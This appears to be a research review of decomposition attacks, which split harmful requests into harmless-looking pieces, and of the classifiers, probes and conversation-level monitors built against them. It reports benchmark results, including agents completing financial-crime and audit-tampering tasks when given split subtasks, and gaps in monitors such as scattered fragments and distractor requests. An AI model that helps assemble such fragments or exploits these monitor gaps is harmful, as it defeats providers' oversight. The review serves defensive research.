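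o3-mini answered most of the questions when asked directly, so there was little reason to split them. The questions had been filtered using Claude's refusals, and some other companies' models, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were more willing to answer. Splitting clearly beat the best jailbreak only against GPT-5 and, with the newer version of the attack, against o3; it did about as well or worse against the other models. Splitting therefore matters most for models that resist jailbreaks well, which are also the ones whose developers have put the most into safeguards.

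Some of the fragments looked harmful. GPT-5 answered only 48% of the sub-questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%, and the attack worked better against models that answered more of them. Refusing fragments therefore gives some protection, but it also means refusing honest users who ask similar questions.

Splitting could in principle help for a reason unrelated to avoiding refusals, since models often do better when they work through a problem in steps. Brown and colleagues tested this on the ordinary WMDP questions, which models answer without objection. Splitting lowered accuracy on these questions compared with asking GPT-4.1 directly, whereas accuracy on the refused questions rose with the number of sub-questions. In another check, Qwen2.5-7B answered its own sub-questions with no strong model involved and scored only about 28% to 33%. The attacker's gain therefore came from the strong model's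 answers, and splitting was worth the loss of accuracy only because the strong model would have refused a direct question.

The uplift shrinks when the attacker starts with a better model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger open-weight models in place of Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-235B scored 73% both alone and with help from GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-72B rose from 68% to 78%. Help from Gemini 2.5 added more, 12 and 20 points respectively. Two other models, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.1 405B, gained 33 and 47 points with Gemini's help, but they had refused some of the questions when working alone. An attacker who first removed those refusals would presumably gain less.

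This is partly because two of the three models that had to agree on each answer, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, are open-weight. The questions are too hard for a model with 7 billion parameters, but someone who can run a much larger one can already get most of the answers from it. BSD therefore measures the uplift for an attacker with modest hardware.

Brown and colleagues also made 15 cybersecurity questions. Uplift on these was smaller, partly because the strong models refused fewer of them.

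### Agents with access to a company's systems

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents that can act, rather than just answer multiple-choice questions. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a chat service. Nearly half of the tasks involve financial crime or tampering with audit records. Each task is split into three to nine subtasks, with a mean of six and a total of 1,522. The agent receives the subtasks one at a time and has no memory of the earlier ones, but its changes to the company's systems remain.

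To check that each subtask was harmless on its own, Kothamasu and colleagues showed them one at a time to three guard models, which are language models trained to recognise harmful text. None of the three had been used to build the benchmark. The guard models labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the subtasks harmless. One person then labelled 150 randomly chosen subtasks and agreed with the guard models in 95% to 99% of cases.

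This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two judges who call nearly everything harmless will usually agree, even if they disagree about the exceptions. Small flag rates also add up over a task. If a guard model flags each subtask independently with 3% probability, about 17% of tasks with six subtasks will contain at least one flagged subtask.

The next table shows how often each agent refused and how often it completed the whole harmful task. For split tasks, refusing any one subtask counts as a refusal.

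| Agent | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

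Safety training did little against split tasks, though it worked well on whole ones. When an agent failed to finish a split task, it had usually made a mistake, such as writing a malformed database command. Refusals accounted for only 3% to 32% of these failures, depending on the agent.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller models GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. After reading records of the runs, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed this to overthinking. Refusals probably also contributed. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 11 percentage points more of the split tasks than GPT-5-mini and completed 20 points fewer, so refusals could explain up to about half of the difference. For the two Claude models, they could explain up to a third. The smaller models ran through the benchmark three times with similar results, but the larger ones only once.

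DecompBench is better evidence about refusals than about uplift. Its weak model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with the refusals removed, completed none of the whole tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues did not test it on the pieces, so it is unknown how many tasks it could have completed that way. GPT-4o split the tasks, which gave the attacker a better planner than a weak model would be.

Splitting may also have made the tasks easier to carry out. Results from Qwen3-Coder-30B give some evidence of this, because it refused less than a quarter of the whole tasks. Among the tasks it did not refuse, it completed about 21% when given whole and 33% when split. This is the reverse of what Brown and colleagues found for harmless questions. A likely reason is that a long task gives an agent many chances to stray from it, and a list of short instructions supplies the plan.

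The uplift here also depends on which model the attacker would otherwise use. GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so an attacker with enough hardware could run it without any provider watching. It completed more of the split tasks than either GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, so switching to one of those two would have brought that attacker no uplift on this benchmark. An attacker with only the small Llama model might have gained more than 40 points.

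How much splitting helps also depends on the tasks. Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of the agents on 365 tasks from an older benchmark, MT-AgentRisk. GPT-5-mini refused only 46% of these tasks when it received them whole, and splitting them raised its completion rate from 33% to 49%, a much smaller gain than on DecompBench.

### From test scores to real harm

Two other studies from 2026 found uplift with different designs. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models on security exercises that they had failed alone and that GPT-5.5 refused under a stricter policy added for the test. With GPT-5.5's help, one model solved 8 of 14, while a smaller model solved only 2 of 21. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded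 model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model on hazardous chemistry tasks.

All of these experiments use small or artificial samples. With 50 questions, the choice of questions alone can produce a standard error of up to 7 percentage points, several times the margins of around 2 points that Brown and colleagues report for most results. Differences of a few points between models, or between splitting and the best jailbreak, could easily come from the choice of questions, but the difference between GPT-5's refusals and its help with split questions is far too large for that. DecompBench has more tasks, but they come from 101 hand-written templates, so many of them are similar.

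The BSD answer key is also uncertain, because it records what three strong models agreed on, and no expert confirmed it. GPT-4.1 wrote the questions and was also one of the three models. Strong models from different companies can share a misconception, and an attacker who repeats it scores a point. Brown and colleagues defend using agreement as a stand-in for truth and cite earlier work that did the same. Agreement is a reasonable measure for comparing attacks, but it can't establish that an attacker would end up with correct information.

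Multiple-choice questions also make the attacker's task easier, because picking from four options is easier than starting with none, and the options suggest what to ask about. Free-form answers avoid this problem but are hard to grade. When Kaunismaa and colleagues planted mistakes in chemistry answers, a grading method that counts technical keywords caught 10.5% of them, and their improved method caught 51%. A single such mistake can ruin a procedure, so a long answer may score highly and still be useless.

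DecompBench mostly avoids the grading problem because three quarters of its checks use fixed rules, such as testing whether a certain row now exists in a database. The rest rely at least partly on GPT-4o's judgement, which agreed with that of one of the paper's authors on 91% of a sample of 150.

These experiments also use a weak model in place of a human attacker. Brown and colleagues call such models cheap but imperfect substitutes for people without expertise. A person may be better than a 7-billion-parameter model at seeing how the pieces fit together, which would make the strong model's help more valuable. But a person can also use a search engine, which would make that help less valuable, and the weak model's score in BSD doesn't account for this. The measured uplift could therefore be too low or too high for a human attacker.

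Real attacks also have more stages than these tests cover. An attacker who gets a correct answer about biology still has to do all the laboratory work. DecompBench goes further and counts a task as complete once the simulated systems are in the state the attacker wanted, but the simulated company has no security staff who might notice and reverse the changes.

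## Tests of monitors that read a single message or exchange

The attackers in these experiments had to avoid the models' refusals, but most of them faced no separate monitor. Brown and colleagues (2025) also tested whether Llama Guard 3, an open guard model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, could recognise the split requests by reading them one at a time. Its AUC was 0.60 on fragments from decomposition attacks, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts.

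They then made the test easier for the defender by training Llama Guard on a fifth of the prompts. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote the attacks in both the training and test sets. Llama Guard's AUC rose to 0.76 for fragments and 0.89 for jailbreaks.

An AUC of 0.76 is still poor for a monitor that must flag very few harmless requests. The last column of the table roughly estimates the recall at a suitable threshold, assuming that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow bell curves of equal width, which real scores may not do.

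| Prompts | Llama Guard 3 | AUC | Implied recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments | As released | 0.60 | about 2% |
| Fragments | Trained on the attack | 0.76 | about 9% |
| Jailbreaks | As released | 0.71 | about 6% |
| Jailbreaks | Trained on the attack | 0.89 | about 28% |

These results depend on how Brown and colleagues labelled the prompts, which was by source question rather than one by one. Prompts from BSD questions, which frontier models usually refuse, counted as unsafe, and prompts from WMDP questions, which those models almost always answer, counted as safe. In the bakery's case, a question about oven times would be unsafe if it was split from a request for the secret recipe, and safe if it was split from a quiz question about sponge cakes. Some of the errors may therefore be unavoidable, because two fragments could have the same wording and opposite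 labels, and no monitor could rank them correctly.

Under the same rule, a jailbreak prompt built around a WMDP question counts as safe, so Llama Guard's score drops when it flags one. The figure of 0.71 therefore probably understates how well it recognises jailbreaks in general.

WMDP questions are also about dangerous subjects, so the safe prompts are harder to separate from the unsafe ones than ordinary traffic would be. They resemble matched controls, but they ask for different facts from those the attacker wants. GPT-4.1 also wrote the BSD questions but not the WMDP ones, so the trained monitor may have learned to recognise differences in style or subject. If so, 0.76 overstates how well it detects harmful intent.

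Brown and colleagues also mapped the prompts in two dimensions, using the activations of another model, Llama 3 8B. Jailbreaks lay near the refused questions, while most fragments lay near the WMDP questions. Splitting a question into more parts made the fragments look more harmless. Such maps can distort distances, but the pattern fits the AUC figures.

### Answers that depend on the question

Disguised and scattered requests give a monitor more to detect because the forbidden content is somewhere in the exchange, though how much of it shows in the output depends on the disguise. A classifier that can process French can recognise a forbidden recipe in French without seeing the request. A recipe hidden in a riddle is harder to detect because the classifier needs enough knowledge to solve the riddle, so a small classifier may fail where a larger one would succeed. If the recipe uses a private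 code word, even a very capable classifier cannot reliably detect it without the instruction that defined the word. Without that instruction, a recipe told as a fairy tale gets the same score as an identical tale written for a child.

Anthropic's first system had separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how the company wrote a "constitution", a list of rules about what is allowed and forbidden, and used Claude to generate training examples from it. The examples included translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased computing by 23.7%.

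Anthropic then invited the public to attack the system for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours, and four of them got detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. Anthropic judged that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works across the questions. Encodings and substitute words were among the most successful techniques. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough.

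Disguise also makes the model's answers less accurate, as the GPQA Diamond results showed. Guessing gives 25% on those four-option questions, so one attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing, while the other preserved about half of it. Because the loss differed so much between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues don't count on it as a defence. Neither attack used a disguise that can be decoded only with the input, so the figures don't show how much that kind reduces accuracy.

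### Reading both sides

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with one exchange classifier. It first evaluates the prompt alone. As the model generates its reply, the classifier evaluates each new batch of tokens together with the prompt and the reply so far, and it can stop the reply at any point. It reuses its earlier computations instead of reprocessing the whole exchange for each batch.

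They expected this to help against scattered requests too, because the text the model reassembles in its reply often resembles the ciphers the classifier had learned to block.

The new classifier needed 50% more compute to run than the old pair because it used a larger model to read outputs. It had no training specific to exchanges. Cunningham and colleagues found that a classifier trained on inputs already worked well when given both sides of an exchange.

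They compared the systems through red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Participants tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and could earn tens of thousands of dollars. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Participants found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old pair of classifiers over 695,000 queries and 2 in the exchange classifier over 226,000, less than half the rate.

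The numbers are so small that, if the two systems were equally robust, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The comparison also combines all kinds of attack, so it doesn't isolate the effect on disguised or scattered content. A second result also suggests that the exchange classifier is more robust. Participants found four attacks that got all eight answers from the old system, taking an average of 27 hours each, but they found only one that worked as well against the exchange classifier, and finding it took 100 hours.

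### Making it affordable

The next step was a cascade of two classifiers. A small one reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to block. The small classifier can therefore use little compute and be overcautious. Together with newer models and other efficiency improvements, the cascade reduced the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. The small classifier still used about 77% of the remaining compute because it read every exchange.

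Cunningham and colleagues then replaced it with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the activations of the model that is answering the user. Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes each token. The model has to compute them anyway, so the probe needs very little extra work. For token *t*, it computes

*z*ₜ = *w* · *a*ₜ + *b*,

where *a*ₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and *w* and *b* are values learned in training. A higher *z*ₜ means that harm is more likely. In an example with open models, the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, and a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations.

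A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens. The training labels apply to whole exchanges, so a probe trained to score every token in a harmful exchange as harmful would start flagging polite openings such as "Thank you for your question". Training therefore gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores as most likely to be harmful, and the probe incurs little penalty for scoring the opening as harmless. Both adjustments made the probe better at catching attacks.

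When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*_final = 0.55 × *z*_probe + 0.45 × *z*_classifier.

The scores are log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. If the probe gives a 90% probability of harm and the classifier gives 30%, the scores are about 2.2 and −0.85. The combined score is about 0.83, which corresponds to a 70% probability of harm. Either monitor can therefore outweigh the other when its probability is closer to 0% or 100%.

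Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier helps because they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested both on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose attempts had not gone into the training data. The probe did almost as well as the classifier, and the combination did substantially better than either. Their scores also agreed less with each other than those of two ordinary classifiers did. The researchers chose the weights for combining the scores on the same data that they used to measure success, which slightly inflates the result, although equal weights did nearly as well. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific questions, which affects the honest users most likely to resemble attackers.

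### Results of the full system

The table compares the four systems. Cost is relative to the old pair of classifiers, and the vulnerabilities are those found in red-teaming.

| System | Cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per 100,000 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
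| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is that the final system uses about one-fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier uses alone. Anthropic estimates this at roughly 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.

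In their abstract, Cunningham and colleagues stress that the final system has a much lower refusal rate than previous systems. In the text, they compare its rate of 0.050% with 0.38%, the published figure for the first generation. That figure was an increase measured on 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant. Their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so the final system is a modest improvement on it. Both of the systems in between had lower refusal rates than the final one.

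Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. This is a strong result for a system that needs so little compute, but one vulnerability is too few to establish how much more robust it is than the others. Even compared with the old pair of classifiers, a gap this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers had also changed the rewards, the protected model and four of the eight questions.

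Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without the probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These experts presumably had more time or skill than most participants, as a determined attacker might. This is a reason to be careful about bounty results in which no universal jailbreak was found.

### Probes at Google DeepMind

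Google has also put probes into use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash computes from the user's input, and the team leaves outputs to future work. It compared the probes with Gemini models instructed to classify the same prompts.

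| Test | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack requests missed | 8.6% | 16.0% | 8.6% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 10.6% | 2.4% |
| Newly disguised requests missed | 20.7% | 33.9% | 42.5% |
| Conversations that turn malicious missed | 13.5% | 20.9% | 26.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Unrelated short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

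The Gemini results only partly support Anthropic's argument that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its internal activations. The probe caught more of the known jailbreaks than either language model did, but it missed about twice as many newly disguised requests as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

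They also found that a combination works best. Letting the probe decide the clear cases and sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error rate than using either alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash for everything. The error bars are wide, and the team chose to count a false positive on unrelated traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack in the overall error rate.

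The simplest probes did worst on very long prompts. The test prompts were mostly computer code, with a harmful request hidden in each, and were close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A probe that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of the requests, because a short request barely changes the average. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed only 3%. This is a good defence against burying a request, but each test prompt contained the whole request in one place. If an attacker scatters the pieces, no group of ten tokens may have a high average score, unless the activations already reflect how the pieces fit together.

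According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks the topic, for example whether a conversation concerns biology. This helps against decomposition because every biology question goes to the stronger classifier, however harmless it looks. But that classifier still has to judge the question, and a request disguised as being about another topic might never reach it.

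### Changes to Anthropic's monitors during 2026

Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to cyberattacks. In July 2026 it re-released Claude Fable 5 with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks "in over 99% of cases" the jailbreak technique that had prompted US export controls. The figure applies to one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier will block requests disguised in new ways.

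Anthropic also decided to refuse more ambiguous requests. Its 2026 account of Fable 5's safeguards sorts security work into four categories, from prohibited to benign. The classifiers are meant to block the first two, including much of the work of professional testers hired to attack a client's systems. Anthropic acknowledges that honest and harmful work of this kind differ in who does it and with what permission, and it intends to keep blocking such requests until it can limit access to people it trusts. The classifiers also block many requests in the third category, low-risk work, to create a "safety margin".

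A larger margin makes decomposition harder because it leaves the attacker fewer acceptable fragments, but honest professionals lose the same answers. Anthropic limits this loss by considering uplift. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding security flaws that other widely available models can't find, but generally wants to allow searches for flaws that those models could find anyway.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes another monitor, in use since June 2026, in which Claude assesses its own conversations. After each of Claude's replies, the monitor adds a short instruction to report whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm is involved and how urgently a person should review it. Claude has already processed the conversation, so the assessment takes little extra computation.

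On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the stronger classifier supplied the reference labels, the test can't count attacks that both missed. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has nevertheless uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Self-assessment happens after the reply, so it can guide a review but can't withhold the answer.

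These monitors can't flag traffic they never read. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months when Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with its contractors. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that even a perfect classifier is ineffective if a software bug or wrong setting lets traffic bypass it. During their own red-teaming, they had found bugs that worked as jailbreaks.

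### When the pieces meet elsewhere

Reading the whole exchange fixes a weakness, because one classifier can then check a code together with its key, or the scattered pieces of a question together. An attacker can still look for a disguise that the model can interpret but the classifier can't, though the red-teaming suggests that finding one now takes many hours.

The red-teaming provides little evidence about decomposition attacks. Participants had to make the guarded model give detailed answers to forbidden questions, and the graders compared those answers with what an unguarded model would have written. This did not test attackers who collect harmless answers and combine them on another computer. Brown and colleagues tested fragments, but their detectors read only the prompts. An exchange classifier would also read the answers, and a surprisingly detailed answer might raise its score.

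It would also raise the score for matched controls. If an honest customer and a rival baker ask the same question and get the same answer, a monitor can tell them apart only with evidence from outside the exchange, such as their other questions.

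## Tests of monitors that read a whole session or one user's history

The easiest place to find those other questions is the same conversation, where the provider doesn't need to link any accounts.

### Rereading the requests at every turn

Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues (2025) designed a monitor for this case in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. Each time the user sends a request, a language model reads all of that user's requests so far, but not the chatbot's answers, and judges whether the requests together serve a harmful goal. In the bakery's case, it would judge the allergy question alone, then the allergy and sugar questions together, then those two with the oven question.

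Yueh-Han and colleagues tested the monitor on their own dataset, DecomposedHarm. Its agent portion has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones. They adapted the harmful tasks from an older benchmark, split each into requests that seem harmless, and had people check the results. They also marked the request at which each harmful goal becomes achievable, which is the last one in 479 of the 582 tasks. A monitor gets credit for a flag at the marked request or earlier. This is generous, because a monitor can get credit for flagging a first request that gives no sign of the goal.

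Pramod and colleagues retested the monitor's prompts on full transcripts built from the same tasks. With the plainest prompt, the open model Gemma 4 26B caught 94% of the harmful transcripts while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones.

The monitor can also be a small model. In a similar test, Pramod and colleagues found that a model with 2 billion parameters still had an AUC of at least 0.90. The main expense is rereading. Suppose that a conversation has 30 messages of 100 tokens each. Reading every message once takes 3,000 tokens, but rereading the whole conversation after every message takes

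100 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 46,500 tokens,

or more than 15 times as many. A monitor that reads only the user's side, and only when a new request arrives, needs far fewer. A provider can also reuse earlier computations, as Anthropic does in its exchange classifier.

Yueh-Han and colleagues found that attacks were harder to recognise when random harmless requests were mixed in. Pramod and colleagues built a harder set of transcripts the same way, with a 50% chance of an unrelated request in each gap between two harmful ones. A typical attack of seven requests then contains about three distractions. Adding them takes the attacker little effort, since the rival baker only has to ask about things like gift cards and parking between the useful questions.

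### Giving guard models more to read

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving an existing guard model the whole series of requests brings the same benefit. It used 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that operate a computer, each made up of steps that look like legitimate work. The guard models read the first step alone, then the first two together, and so on. The table shows the share of tasks they flagged.

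| Guard model | First step | First two | First three | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.1% | 11.6% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 2.3% | 5.3% | 11.5% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 1.4% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 15.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.9% | 3.5% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

Reading more steps helped, but even the best guard model missed nearly three quarters of the tasks when it could read every step. Size made no difference among the three versions of Qwen3Guard, another family of open guard models. Feng and colleagues suspect that training data limits these models.

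The guard models read only the instructions and did not see the agents' actions, which would have been useful evidence. In one of the agent systems, a judge model that knew the harmful goal found harmful behaviour in 23% of tasks after the first step and in 68% after three. The test also contains no harmless tasks, so it gives no false-positive rate. A lower threshold might have caught many more attacks, but these results don't show how many honest users it would have flagged.

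Pramod and colleagues describe a similar finding by Hills, Caspary and Stickland (2026), who studied an agent that spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more history missed the task, but one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### The harm window

Even a correct flag can come at the wrong time. If it comes too late, the harm is done, and if it comes too early, the monitor is interrupting work that may still be harmless. Pramod and colleagues therefore define a harm window for each harmful transcript τ:

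*W*(τ) = [*E*(τ), *O*_exec(τ)].

*E* is the first message in which the agent commits to an action that is harmful in itself. *O* is the message in which the agent commits to the overall goal. *O*_exec, the message that carries out that goal, is identified as the first tool call at or after *O*.

Suppose the bakery's assistant is an agent that can open files and send emails, and a rival is leading it step by step towards giving away the recipe.

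| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Drafts a friendly email to an outside address | Early |
| 12 | Announces that it will open the locked recipe file (*E*) | In the window |
| 20 | Announces that it will email the recipe to the rival (*O*) | In the window |
| 21 | Sends the email (*O*_exec) | In the window |
| 23 | Reports that the email has gone | Late |

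The window runs from message 12 to message 21. That is ten messages, which is also the median for decomposition attacks in the benchmark.

If *t*\*(θ) is the position of a monitor's first flag at the score threshold θ, or infinity if there is none, the monitor's task is to maximise

*P*(*t*\*(θ) ∈ *W*(τ) | τ is harmful)

while keeping

*P*(*t*\*(θ) < ∞ | τ is harmless) ≤ 0.1.

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark, which has about 6,200 transcripts. For the decomposition attacks, they took the requests from DecomposedHarm and had Gemma 4 26B write the agent's messages and simulate its tools. The table gives results with Gemma 4 26B also serving as the monitor. In the last two columns, the monitor may wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts.

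| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The full history | The intent behind the tasks | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Passages that a first model call picks from the history | The passages | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
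| Requests and tool results (plainest sequential prompt) | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

The full history raised AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 and cut the share of missed attacks from 22% to 4%. But the monitor with the highest AUC placed its first flag in the window in only one case in six, and the monitor that did so most often succeeded in half of cases. That figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for scoring. When they chose them on separate transcripts, the share of flags in the window fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

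The score of 0.90 is surprisingly high for a monitor reading one message at a time, since Llama Guard scored 0.60 on single fragments in the tests by Brown and colleagues (2025). The difference is probably that the agent's actions can look harmful even when the attacker's requests don't. In 91% of the harmful decomposition transcripts, the model that labelled them found at least one action that was harmful in itself, such as entering an account without permission. Gemma, which wrote the agent's messages, also had access to the harmful goal and sometimes acted on it before the user had asked. The bakery's chatbot only gives harmless answers, so a monitor would have much less evidence of an attack on it.

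#### Early flags

Almost all of the badly timed flags were early. In a sample of 21 that Pramod and colleagues inspected, the monitors had often reacted to preparations that did no direct harm. In one of the 21, the transcript contained nothing harmful up to that point. The monitor that judges intent often flagged the user's request one message too early, just before the agent committed to it. A grace period of four messages before *E* raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five monitors the researchers checked.

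Many of these early flags would be useful to a provider. If the agent has just drafted a deceptive email, a human reviewer would probably want to know before it sends anything. But on this measure, an early flag scores no higher than missing the attack entirely. This scoring suits a monitor that blocks automatically better than one that sends cases to a reviewer, because early automatic blocks would also stop honest users, who often take the same first steps.

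#### Flags on refused requests

Pramod and colleagues also tested whether monitors respond to what the agent does or to how bad the conversation sounds. They copied each harmful transcript up to a certain point and then had the agent refuse. If it refuses at *E*, it has done nothing harmful, so they count any flag as a false positive. With most of the monitor models, the monitors that judge actions flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, far above the 10% limit. With every model except the smallest, the monitor that judges intent gave the refusal itself a suspicion score of 8.0 to 9.3 out of 10.

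A stateful monitor should keep a record of requests that the agent has refused. If a customer asks a bakery's chatbot for the secret recipe and the chatbot refuses, the bakery has still learnt something about that customer, and the monitor should take it into account when the customer later asks about sugar and oven time. Blocking the refused request achieves nothing, so whether flagging it is a mistake depends on what the provider does with the flag.

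In these tests, judging the agent's action gave slightly lower AUC than judging intent, but better timing. Judging the action also worked for prompt injection, where the harmful instruction comes from a tool result, while judging intent was close to guessing.

### Withholding the answer that completes the task

In a conversation without tools, there may be no harmful action to wait for. The harm is that the user learns enough to carry out the task elsewhere. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore try to find the first turn at which delivering the model's answer would give the user enough. They define it as

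*t*\* = min{*t* : Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1}.

Here *t*\* is the right turn to block, whereas in the previous formulas it was the turn of the monitor's first flag. *x*ₜ is the conversation so far, including the new request and the model's draft answer, and *g* is the harmful goal. Suff is 1 if the information in *x*ₜ would let a capable person achieve *g*, and 0 otherwise. In a harmless conversation Suff is never 1, so *t*\* is infinite.

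A monitor needs to see the chatbot's draft answer because the same question can get a safe reply or a dangerous one, and the question alone doesn't show which. If a customer who already has the ingredients and quantities asks about baking, the chatbot might reply that most sponges need about half an hour, or it might give the exact time and temperature from the secret recipe.

Shen and colleagues built their monitor, TurnGate, by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to read the draft and then pass or block it. They started with 200 harmful and 200 harmless questions in each of chemistry and cybersecurity, and generated 20 conversations from each question. The harmless conversations use the same technical vocabulary as the harmful ones, so they are closer to matched controls than ordinary chat is. They first trained TurnGate on labelled turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward it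 for blocking at *t*\* and penalise it for blocking too early, for letting the decisive answer through and for blocking a harmless conversation.

The table compares it with other monitors on conversations built from questions not used in training. A harmful conversation counts as missed if the monitor blocks it after *t*\* or never blocks it.

| Monitor | Harmless blocked | Harmful blocked early | Harmful blocked at *t*\* | Harmful missed |
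|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.7% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 78.8% |
| Sequential monitor with GPT-5.2 | 35.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 reading requests and answers | 17.4% | 7.3% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-4B reading requests and answers | 24.7% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 70.8% |
| TurnGate | 16.6% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 17.7% |

The sequential monitor did far worse here than on DecomposedHarm, even though it used a stronger model. It stopped 59% of the harmful conversations in time and wrongly blocked 35% of the harmless ones. Two differences between the datasets probably explain this. In this dataset, the users only want information, so there is no agent breaking into anything, and the harmless users ask about the same technical subjects as the attackers.

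Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor needs to read the model's answers as well as the user's requests. The argument is sound in principle, but their table gives it little direct support. GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it read the answers than when it read only requests as part of the sequential monitor, although it also blocked half as many harmless conversations. TurnGate did better than Qwen3-4B, the same model without the training, which shows that the training worked. Measuring the value of the answers would require a second TurnGate trained on requests alone, which the main results do not include.

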